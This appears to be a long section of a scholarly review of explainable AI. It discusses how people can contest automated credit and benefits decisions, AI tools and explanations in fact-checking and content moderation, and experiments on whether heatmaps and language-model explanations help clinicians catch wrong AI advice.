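LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. For an applicant at 0.6, the model's estimate falls as $x$ rises, although the true chance of repaying goes up. A LIME explanation would faithfully show the model's falling slope, and the applicant could correctly conclude that some of the nearby estimates are wrong. But the bank rightly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, because the faulty estimates stay on the correct side of the threshold. With real models, the applicant must also know that LIME's linear formula fits the model closely, since a poor fit alone can give the slope the wrong sign.

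An anchor can conflict with a person's belief about which reasons are good enough for a decision. In the credit data, a second tree refused all 83 training applicants who had a poor checking-account status and wanted a loan for longer than about 31 months. Someone might believe that applicants with good savings deserve approval even for long loans. Ten of the 83 had good savings, so if that belief is right, the model was wrong to refuse them.

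The argument of Freiesleben and colleagues needs a qualification here. If an applicant is one of the ten and the belief is correct, the refusal is wrong in her own case, not just in some nearby case. But she could have reached that conclusion from the savings rule and her bank statement, without seeing the anchor.

All this depends on rules of thumb that are often unsound. A bank may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues add that nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so proof of a nearby error is a very weak reason for reversing a decision. Such proof might still meet Huang and Grote's lower standard and trigger a review, but an office that reviewed every case with a nearby error might have to review nearly all its cases.

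### Seven models against three

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can work better. One is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that are equally accurate overall give different outputs for the same person. This can happen because training involves choices that the data do not settle, including arbitrary ones such as the random numbers it starts from.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its formula with a neural network. It trains ten networks in the same way from different random starts, and seven flag the claimant while three do not. Given her true features and the office's threshold, only one decision is epistemically correct, although nobody knows which. If the office should flag her, three of the networks are wrong about her, and if it should clear her, seven are. So at least 30% are wrong either way. In general,

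$$\Pr(\hat d \neq d) \;\ge\; \min\{\Pr(\hat d = 1),\ \Pr(\hat d = 0)\}.$$

The probabilities here are taken over all the models the training procedure might have produced, and the theorem assumes that the person's recorded data are correct.

The bound of 0.3 therefore applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows whether it flags the claimant. It does not mean that her flag has a 30% chance of being wrong. The office is using one of the seven networks that flag her, and those seven are either all right or all wrong about her. The chance that they are wrong depends on how the networks' mistakes are related. If each network were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and both answers were equally likely at the outset, a seven-to-three split would make the flag about 97% likely to be correct. But networks trained on the same records tend to share mistakes, so the split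 is much weaker evidence than that.

The bound also doesn't depend on whether the office's own network is in the majority. If only three of the ten had flagged the claimant and the office was using one of those three, the bound would still be 0.3. Her complaint would be much stronger, though, because the office's procedure usually clears people with her file. And if all ten networks had learned the same bias from the inspectors' records, they might all flag her, and the bound would then be zero.

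A sample as small as ten networks also tends to understate the disagreement. If the procedure flagged her exactly half the time, the true bound would be 0.5, but groups of ten would give about 0.38 on average.

The split does show that the claimant's flag was partly a matter of luck. Unless the office has a reason to prefer its network to the three that clear her, it cannot defend the flag just by pointing to the network's output. This is a good argument for having someone examine her file, but it seems a weaker one for clearing her outright, since the office has no better reason to prefer the three. The case for examining her file is strongest when the networks' scores are far apart, because this suggests that the training data contain little about people like her.

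Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that organisations tell people how much their results vary between such models. The organisation should draw the comparison models at random and without regard to the person's file, because otherwise it could choose ten that give the same result.

### Wrong data and missing facts

A decision is easier to challenge when the input data are wrong. Suppose a clerk recorded the claimant's stay in hospital as a change of address, and her move to her sister's home as a second change. If a hospital stay does not count, she has moved only once, which is not "repeatedly". Her score under the original formula drops from 6 to 2, and the office has to clear her. It could refuse only by claiming that its model is wrong about people who score 2, but it relies on that model every day. Freiesleben and colleagues state as a theorem that if the model's decisions are epistemically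 correct, and a person proves that her true features would have produced a different decision, then the decision she received is not epistemically correct.

To use this argument, she has to see what the office has on file and find out what the model would do with the corrected facts. Banks make similar errors, such as attaching a court judgment to the wrong person because two people share a name. An applicant who knows only what she wrote on the form can't notice such an error.

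The remaining kind of evidence consists of facts that the model never considered. A professor who suspects a student of using a chatbot would look at the student's earlier drafts, but a model that judges only the finished answers cannot. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if considering them would change the decision. The hospital letter could be an example. Suppose that 60% of people who score 6 have committed fraud, and that 2% of the fraudsters and 20% of the others were in hospital when their reports were due. Out of 100 people with this score, about one fraudster and eight honest people could then produce such a letter. The letter therefore lowers the probability that the claimant committed fraud from 60% to about 13%.

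The case for making the office take the letter into account rests on a principle that Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to, that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that an ideal model with extra facts makes no more wrong decisions on average than an ideal model without them. This holds for a threshold of 50%, but at other thresholds the number of mistakes can go up. Suppose an office investigates anyone with more than a 10% chance of fraud, and each person in a group of 100 has an 8% chance. It investigates nobody and misses eight fraudsters. If a new fact divides the group into 50 people with a 12% chance and 50 with a 4% chance, the office investigates the first 50. It now wrongly suspects 44 people and misses two fraudsters, so it makes 46 mistakes instead of eight. But a threshold of 10% implies that missing a fraudster is nine times as bad as suspecting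 an innocent person, and on that weighting the total harm falls from 72 to 62. On average, extra evidence cannot increase the harm as the office itself measures it.

In practice the office will not have figures on hospital stays, which is why its model ignores them. The claimant then has to explain why the letter matters and negotiate with the office. Some wrong decisions will stand whatever evidence the person presents. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with hopeless finances who would have repaid after winning the lottery.

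### What counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote consider several ways a decision can be wrong and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would help the person affected discover the error.

A counterfactual explanation can help people challenge discrimination. "If you had been white, we would have offered you an interview" may be enough by itself to justify a demand for review. Behm's case is harder because, even if a better score on the personality test would have got him hired, he still has to show that his illness lowered the score and that it has little to do with how well he works.

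The larger difficulty, raised by Bordt and colleagues, is that an organisation can choose among many true counterfactuals. An employer might have hired a man called Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it is not the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, but he can do so only if he learns of it. Testing each attribute separately may not be enough, because a model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With five protected attributes of two values each, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

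A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. This makes sense for most vegans, who may get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much. His diagnosis is overruling evidence in Freiesleben's sense. The counterfactual doesn't prove anything here, but Yaojun can use it to work out which fact about himself to bring up, if he knows enough about iron, anaemia and fatigue to make the connection.

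Counterfactuals are a poor way to expose simple errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her that she needed a ratio below some figure, and she knew that hers was already lower, she would spot the mistake. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about something else. Showing her the record and asking if it is correct would be easier and more reliable.

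### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, a limited number of times. Kenji could then ask about race whether or not the employer wanted to mention it. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same, so that people can test corrected data. The organisation would no longer control which true explanations people receive, and people could use what they alone know about their lives.

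The main reason to limit the number of questions is that the answers reveal the model and sometimes private information about the people in its training data. The benefits office's formula has only two inputs, so a claimant who knows her own score would need three more answers to reconstruct it. A larger model takes many more questions, but a company could still lose a trade secret, or a fraudster could work out what to avoid. Huang and Grote fear that such gaming would be easiest for people who are already privileged, which could make inequality worse. But a strict limit also weakens the protection, because nobody can check 31 combinations of attributes with ten questions.

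The limit would matter less if people knew what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with headaches whose doctor asks about recent lifestyle changes. The patient knows her own life better than anyone but doesn't know which parts of it matter. Behm might never have thought to ask about the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that organisations publish more about how their models generally work. They also suggest, as Vredenburgh does, that caseworkers help people choose their questions. A caseworker who has seen fifty similar disputes would also know where the model tends to go wrong.

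Caseworkers are expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. They observe that the alternatives, such as judging systems only by their outcomes, also have a drawback, because they leave the individual with nothing they can do. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and question whether an organisation that cannot afford to support challenges should automate the decision at all. They argue that European law may already entitle people to the evidence their paper describes.

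The measures differ a good deal, however, in how much work they require and how much they reveal about the model. Showing the claimant her file and reading her hospital letter would take some staff time, but it would deal with most of the errors in her case and reveal nothing about the model. Repeated questions are most valuable when someone suspects discrimination, because neither a correct file nor a sympathetic official will show that the model treats black applicants differently.

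All of these procedures require the person to act. Someone who is ill or afraid of the office may not challenge the decision, so an office that waits for complaints will mostly correct mistakes that affect the people best able to complain.

### Contesting the system

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) describes contestability as an emerging counterpart to explainability in the design of trustworthy AI. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) looks beyond the single decision and treats contestability as a quality of a whole system, which must be open and responsive to disputes throughout its life, including during its design.

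If thirty claimants in a year win their appeals with hospital letters, an office that handles each appeal separately will reverse thirty flags and issue thirty more the next year. On the broader view of contestability, the office should learn from the appeals and add a question about illness to its form, which would also protect people who never appeal. It should also have let claimants dispute, before it launched the system, whether the system should count changes of address at all.

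Huang and Grote prefer their narrower definition because defending a system to the public takes different information from challenging one decision. A summary of error rates may help defend the system but be useless for challenging a decision. The distinction is helpful, but a single dispute can involve both the decision and the system. The claimant may begin by contesting her own flag and discover that her real objection is to the threshold of 4. The evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe cannot help her challenge that threshold, because they take the office's standards as given.

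The broader view at least gives people a chance to raise that objection. How to put this view into practice is less clear, and Alfrink and colleagues note that researchers have tested little of this design knowledge with the people who would have to use it.

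## Disinformation: explanations when the truth of a claim is disputed

When a platform labels a post as false, the post's author may want to contest the label, and everyone who sees the post has to decide whether to believe it. An explanation could help both, but they need different things from it.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people. Misinformation is the same kind of content spread by mistake. Nobody can check all of it by hand, so platforms and fact-checking organisations use AI for part of the work.

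### From claim to verdict

Fact-checkers choose a claim, look for evidence, reach a verdict and publish an article that explains it. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents and found AI tools in use at every step.

Some fact-checkers used tools that monitor social media or live debates for claims worth checking. A Nigerian journalist had noticed that one tool picked out figures and superlatives such as "highest" and "lowest". Most of the others had not thought much about how these tools worked, because a poor suggestion does little harm.

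To gather evidence, the fact-checkers interviewed used software that estimates where a photo was taken or spots automated accounts. Several had also tried chatbots and received wrong answers, though the interviews date from mid-2024 and chatbots have improved since. Fact-checkers want court records, official statistics and original recordings as sources, whereas most automated systems relied on news articles and Wikipedia.

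At the verdict stage, they used detectors that estimate whether a picture or recording is AI-generated, often running several on the same file. They did not trust AI to decide whether a claim was true. When publishing, those whose first language was not English sometimes had a chatbot edit or summarise their text.

### Why people dispute the verdicts

Claims are often only partly true. The American site PolitiFact rates them on a six-point scale, and two careful people may disagree about where a claim belongs. Developers of automated systems often merge such labels. Warren and colleagues note that some replace "mixture", "unproven" and "undetermined" with the single label "not enough information", although a half-true claim needs a different explanation from one that nobody has been able to test.

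Evidence also changes. PolitiFact judges a statement by the information available when the person made it (Kotonya and Toni, 2020, *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*). A claim about a new virus could therefore be rated true in March and turn out to be wrong by June. A reader who finds the old verdict in July may think the fact-checkers were careless or dishonest.

Calling a post disinformation is a claim about its author's intent as well as its accuracy. Someone who posted that most of the people who died last month had received the vaccine may have wanted to frighten people, or may have copied the figure from a newspaper and drawn the wrong conclusion. The text is the same in both cases, so a model given only the text cannot distinguish them.

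Many readers also distrust fact-checkers. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 70% of Republicans, and 48% of Americans overall, said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side.

Finally, mistakes restrict speech. Labelling a true statement as false discourages people from believing it, and removing it hides it from them. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that if a tool only marked posts true or false, without explanations, "it would be censorship". Leaving false posts unlabelled also does harm, because readers who see labels on some posts may assume that someone has checked the rest.

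### What fact-checkers want from an explanation

Warren's participants publish their reasoning in enough detail for readers to repeat it, and they wanted the same from AI. One described telling readers which website to open, which database to search and which page to look at. Another avoided paid detection tools because her readers could not run them.

They wanted to see how the system reached its verdict, in terms that a journalist understands, such as which posts it searched and for which words. One tool had linked to a 20-page paper on deep learning, which was no help. They also wanted specific evidence, such as the exact moment in a video when the lips move wrongly, and enough detail for someone else to repeat the check.

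Several fact-checkers could not interpret the confidence percentages that detectors give. One asked what the difference was between 65% and 74%. Another said that a 70% score with no explanation would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a warning that a key report came from a scientist with a history of retracted papers. If information is missing, fact-checkers want to know what it is so that they can phone someone who has it.

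Kotonya and Toni had drawn up a different list, taking seven criteria from general work on explaining machine learning and adding an eighth, impartiality. They then checked which criteria the designers of ten explainable fact-checking systems had addressed.

| Criterion | What it requires of an explanation | Systems out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actionable | corrects the claim or shows which part is wrong | 0 |
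| Causal | rests on a full model of cause and effect | 0 |
| Chronological | reflects the date of the claim and the evidence then available | 0 |
| Impartial | is free of bias from the sources | 2 |
| Interactive | lets users give feedback | 2 |
| Coherent | fits natural laws and what the user already knows | 3 |
| Parsimonious | contains little redundant text | 7 |
| Context-full | appears together with the claim and its context | 10 |

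Warren and colleagues object that these criteria reflect what developers assume makes a good explanation. Their participants supported some of them, including impartiality, but the list leaves out replicability and uncertainty, so a system could meet all eight criteria and still leave a fact-checker unable to repeat the check. Keeping explanations brief can also make both harder to include. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, though. Kotonya and Toni also call for explanations that cover the whole process and identify the missing evidence when nobody can verify a claim, but they present these as future work.

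The participants disagreed about whether an explanation must be faithful to how the system works. Three would accept an unfaithful explanation if it was easy to pass on to readers, but another worried that a system might make up an account of its method. Human fact-checkers have a similar problem. Several struggled to say how they reach a verdict, and one spoke of instinct. Their research can be chaotic, but the article they publish afterwards justifies the verdict with an orderly argument, which readers can judge by following the links. The article does not record everything that led to the verdict.

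These are the wishes of ten people, and the interviews cannot show whether fulfilling them would make verdicts more accurate.

### Highlighted words and an evidence trail

The vaccine post shows why specific evidence matters so much. Suppose it refers to a region with a million inhabitants.

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inhabitants | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Deaths last month | 95 | 50 |
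| Deaths per 100,000 | 10 | 100 |

The post is accurate, because 95 of the 145 people who died, or 66%, had received the vaccine. A model given only the text flags it as misleading, and a feature attribution highlights "died" and "vaccine". The highlights may be entirely faithful to the model, since many posts with those words in the training data may have been labelled misleading.

Suppose that only half the inhabitants had received the vaccine and the numbers of deaths were the same. The death rate would be 19 per 100,000 among vaccinated people and 10 per 100,000 among the others, so the post would give readers some reason to doubt the vaccine. The model would still flag the post and highlight the same words, because the text would be the same. The original post is misleading because of the actual vaccination rate, which is not in the text.

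If $c$ is the share of people who have received the vaccine, and $r$ is their risk of death divided by everyone else's, vaccinated people account for most deaths whenever

$$c\,r > 1-c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c > \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

Here $r$ is 0.1, so the threshold is about 91%. Even if a vaccine prevents nine in ten deaths, posts of this kind will be true once more than 91% of people have had it.

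An evidence trail for the post could run as follows.

1. Quote the claim and give its date.
2. Link to the official table of deaths, which lists 95 vaccinated people among 145. The claim's figure is correct.
3. Link to the vaccination register, which lists 950,000 of the million inhabitants.
4. Divide deaths by inhabitants, which gives 10 per 100,000 for vaccinated people and 100 for the others.
5. Note that the table does not give ages. If older people are more likely to have had the vaccine and also more likely to die, the comparison understates how well it works.
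6. Conclude that the figure is right, but that unvaccinated people were ten times as likely to die.

A reader can check each step in a few minutes without trusting the fact-checker or the model. Fact-checkers who define "misleading" differently could all accept the conclusion in step 6, which avoids part of the dispute over the word. Warren and colleagues report that some organisations, including Full Fact in Britain, already publish verdicts as sentences instead of labels. A verdict in this form does not settle whether a platform should act against the post.

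If an employee put the trail together after the model flagged the post, the trail justifies the flag but doesn't explain what caused it. An author who suspects that the platform flags anything critical of vaccines would learn more from the highlights, because a model that reacts mainly to the word "vaccine" is probably flagging posts for their topic.

### Experiments with readers and journalists

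In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) asked 180 Americans to judge 12 political headlines, each with a true-or-false label from a simulated automated fact-checker. One group saw only the label. The others also saw one of five explanations: three styles of word highlighting (including LIME and SHAP), excerpts from news articles, or comments from social media. Only the SHAP display significantly raised agreement with the label, from 3.24 to 3.49 on a four-point scale. Average agreement with the news excerpts was 3.31. No explanation changed how willing people were to share the headlines.

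This is weak evidence in favour of highlighted words. Each group had only 30 people, and the labels were always correct, so the experiment could not show whether SHAP would have made people agree with wrong labels. The excerpts gave people much less than an evidence trail would. Lim and Perrault also used only headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated plainly true or false, which excludes cases like the vaccine post.

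*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such cases because half of its eight news items mixed true content with false or misleading content. The participants, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, rated how true each item was, saw a simulated AI's rating, and then rated the item again. The AI was wrong about two of the eight items. One group saw only the AI's rating, a second also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third read a short explanation in ordinary language.

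With the AI's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the AI's own 75%. The journalists scored 88% alone and 89% with help, which is not a significant difference. These averages include the people who saw no explanation, so they measure the effect of the AI's help as a whole.

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the written explanations improved the crowdworkers' performance, because crowdworkers who read them did not do significantly worse than journalists, while those who saw highlights did. But the gap was also not quite significant without any explanation, and each version had only seven to ten journalists, far too few to show that two groups perform equally well. The written explanations plausibly helped, but this comparison is weak evidence that they did.

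Both kinds of explanation raised the crowdworkers' trust in the AI. On the two items the AI got wrong, participants became less accurate after seeing its rating, and crowdworkers followed it more than journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues warn that written explanations can lead laypeople to trust wrong predictions blindly, which would fit the overreliance found in other experiments. But their figures for these items combine all three versions, so they do not separate the effect of an explanation from that of the rating itself.

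People wrote the explanations, partly from Snopes, to imitate what an ideal system might one day produce. A language model's explanations could contain mistakes that these did not.

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 406 people that is almost certainly the same experiment as in the first paper, because both report 600 recruits, 167 exclusions and the same test statistics. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence. The second paper adds participants' written answers. About 69% of their answers on how they judge an article mentioned the reputation of its source. Among participants who had seen only the AI's rating, 20% asked how the AI had reached it, compared with 8% of those who had read a written explanation.

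A study at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology did not find the same rise in trust. In *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025) showed 344 people an online discussion about vaccines in which an AI had flagged two of the six comments. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5.17 among people who saw only the flags, 4.58 among those who also saw explanations, and 4.67 among those who saw explanations with a confidence score. In the text, the researchers call the difference between the first two groups significant, but the corrected p-value in their table is 0.14, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

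The effect on agreement is clearer. Median agreement with the flags was 6 without explanations and 5 with them, a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. The explanations listed the features the AI had treated as signs of disinformation, so anyone who found those features unconvincing had a reason to doubt the flag. But Bezzaoui and colleagues did not measure whether participants judged the comments correctly, so we don't know whether such doubts were justified.

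Another option is to explain how a labelling system works in general. Epstein and colleagues asked 1,473 Americans how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines. Some participants saw warning labels on the false ones, supposedly from a system that combined AI with ratings by ordinary people. The labels increased participants' preference for sharing true headlines over false ones. Describing how the system worked seemed to strengthen this effect slightly but did not raise trust in the labels. As in Lim and Perrault's experiment, the labels were always right.

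### Fact-checks written by language models

Language models now write fact-checks that the public reads. On the social network X, users can propose Community Notes, which are short corrections to posts. Other users rate each note, and an algorithm displays it under the post if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since July 2025, X has let outside users run AI programs that write notes, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a report that eight such programs write half of all notes.

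*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system in which people can suggest changes to a model's draft note. The model revises the note, and this repeats until it has a stable "helpful" rating or two weeks have passed. The paper cites early evidence that AI writers already outperform the average human writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* reports that AI speeds up the process and increases the number of notes that raters find helpful, while people still decide which notes appear.

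Speed matters because notes have typically appeared only after about 80% of the activity on a post was over. A model can draft a note in seconds, but raters still need time to assess it.

A note has to persuade people with different loyalties, which is close to what Binns asks of a public justification. Helpfulness does not guarantee truth, but on some subjects helpful notes also seem to be accurate. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate.

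*Needs More Ratings* also points out that language models make it easier to create persuasive false content. For example, a false note could copy the evidence trail for the vaccine post and change only the vaccination rate, to 60%. With correct arithmetic, the death rates would then come out at about 16 per 100,000 for vaccinated people and 12.5 for the others, and readers would conclude that the vaccine makes death more likely. A model could also introduce this error accidentally by misreading a table. Only someone who opened the vaccination register would notice that the rate was wrong.

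Most readers will not open a linked source, so they depend on raters who do. AI can produce drafts much faster than volunteers can check the links in them.

### What a platform owes the author of a post

Readers can ignore a note on a post, but removing the post takes away its author's audience. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires hosting services to send people "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when restricting their content or accounts. The table lists what a statement must contain, taken from *Record Sufficiency* (2026), and adds two invented statements about the vaccine post.

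| Required content | A thin statement | A statement that the author can contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | removal | removal throughout the EU until the author adds the vaccination rate |
| The facts and circumstances behind it | harmful health misinformation | the post omits that 95% of people have had the vaccine (link to the register) |
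| Whether the platform used automated means | yes | a model flagged the post and an employee confirmed the decision |
| The legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it | health policy | section 4 covers accurate figures that omit facts needed to interpret them |
| The possibilities for redress | link to the help pages | link to the appeal form |

An author who receives the thin statement can only insist that her figure is right, which the platform may not dispute. With the fuller one, she can challenge the vaccination rate or argue that section 4 does not apply. She might also accept both points but object that removing a true statement is too harsh when a note under the post would have been enough.

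The required contents do not include how a model arrived at its output, so a platform can comply without providing a feature attribution or any other technical explanation. The required contents are enough for an author who wants to defend her post, but not for one who suspects that the model flags posts by topic.

The duty applies to restrictions, so it covers a labelled post that the platform shows to fewer people. It is less clear what the post's author can demand when the platform only adds a warning, or when other users attach a note.

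Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that opened in September 2023. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), the database is meant to let users, researchers and policymakers scrutinise how platforms enforce their rules. *Record Sufficiency* reports that studies of the database have found large differences in what platforms submit, and *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites a study of how the database falls short of its regulatory objectives.

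Such differences make comparisons unreliable. If one platform files the vaccine post under health misinformation and another files it under a general breach of its terms, researchers cannot use their misinformation totals to tell which platform removes more of it. Even with consistent records, a researcher who can count the removals a platform reports as automated would still need the post and the evidence to judge whether a particular removal was right.

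*Towards More Granular Reasoning* uses language models to match the database's broad categories to platforms' own terms and conditions. This could make vague statements more specific, but the clause a model finds afterwards may not be the one the platform applied.

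## Medicine: explanations when a clinician must decide

In medicine, a later event often shows who was right, whereas no later event will show whether the vaccine post was misleading. If an AI system marks a shadow on a scan as cancer and the radiologist disagrees, a biopsy can settle the matter within days. Hospitals can therefore count their own mistakes and the software's, which platforms can rarely do. The count has gaps because doctors don't take biopsies from people who seem healthy, and a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered without it.

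The clinician who reads the explanation is an expert but has little time. The patient has the most at stake and has to consent to treatment. Two patients with the same tumour and the same odds may reasonably choose differently, because one dreads surgery more than a recurrence.

Clinicians, patients and regulators need different information. A clinician may have a few minutes to decide whether to follow a recommendation for one patient. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians wanted to know why software had flagged a patient as high-risk so that they could decide what to do. They asked for explanations mostly when the prediction did not match their own judgement. A patient needs to know what is likely to happen under each option. A regulator decides whether hospitals may use the software, and needs to know how often it is wrong across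 thousands of patients.

### A biased model and 457 clinicians

Regulators have hoped that clinicians who see an explanation will notice when an AI system goes wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a study published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The descriptions included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

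Each clinician was due to see nine patients. Two were seen without AI as a baseline, one with advice from an imaginary colleague, and six with an AI model's ratings of the three diseases. For three of these six, the ratings came from a standard model. For the other three, they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap on the X-ray as an explanation, and 231 to see only the ratings.

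Without AI, the clinicians' assessments were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, as The Hospitalist reports it.

| | Ratings alone | Ratings with heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With three assessments per patient, a loss of 11.3 points means about one extra mistake for every three patients. The extra mistakes were mainly diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have. Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points (calculated from unrounded figures), but the reduction was not statistically significant. The uncertainty range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have done nothing or prevented more than half of the loss, but they clearly did not prevent all of it.

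### Why the heatmaps did not expose the bias

The researchers had expected the clinicians to notice the model's bias. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought its heatmaps obviously highlighted areas unrelated to the illness. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces a heatmap that highlights bones outside the lungs. Bone density reveals a person's age, and the model was using age to predict pneumonia. This patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

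To benefit from that heatmap, a clinician would have had to treat the highlighted bones as the real basis of the rating, when she might easily take them for a blurred picture of the lungs. She would then have to work out that bones could be a proxy for age, conclude that the rating was weak evidence about this patient's lungs, and set aside a number she had already seen. The heatmap shows only where the highlights are. According to Jabbour, the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

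A heatmap can be even harder to interpret when it highlights the right place. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes an "interpretability gap", which leaves the reader to guess what the model used in the highlighted area. If the highlights fall on the lower left of a mole and the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the model used it. But the model may have used a ruler or surgical pen mark in the same area, and the heatmap would look the same.

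The bias would have been easier to see across many patients. Someone who sorted a thousand of the model's pneumonia ratings by age would notice the jump at 80 without a heatmap. Each clinician in the experiment saw a biased model's ratings for only three patients, and so had little chance of spotting a pattern.

The study was an online survey whose participants were younger than average and were not specialists in reading X-rays. Radiologists might have questioned the highlighted bones. Other experiments suggest that expertise only partly protects against wrong advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct,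 but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Heatmaps have also added little when the AI was helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency heatmap raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight in the review (15.7%) rated as having a low risk of bias.

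### Written reasons and cited sources

Language models can offer a clinician an argument to follow or a source to read, which a heatmap cannot. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested the use of sources with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question with links to what it found. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. For each question they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and answered again.

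The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they switched answers depended heavily on the sources.

| | A source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

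These results complicate Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. The physicians checked the sources because the experimenters required it, and the check was informative. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when a usually reliable check fails, it can lead a doctor to give up a correct diagnosis.

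The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the physicians themselves decided what counted as support. A physician already inclined to accept a wrong answer may read its sources generously, so the apparent support may be partly a result of the change of mind.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, which gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points)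 were not statistically significant.

This is among the best results for explanations in medicine, but part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusts for this difference. Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with only a diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect.

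Spitzer and colleagues believe that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists recognise its mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw only a diagnosis. With the list, they gave its wrong first entry between 63% and 80% of the time. They also agreed with correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94%) as when it did not (91%), which suggests they were not checking the steps closely.

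*AI Consilium* (2026) cites another experiment, in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained many errors. It also describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors and AI together were not clearly better than AI alone.

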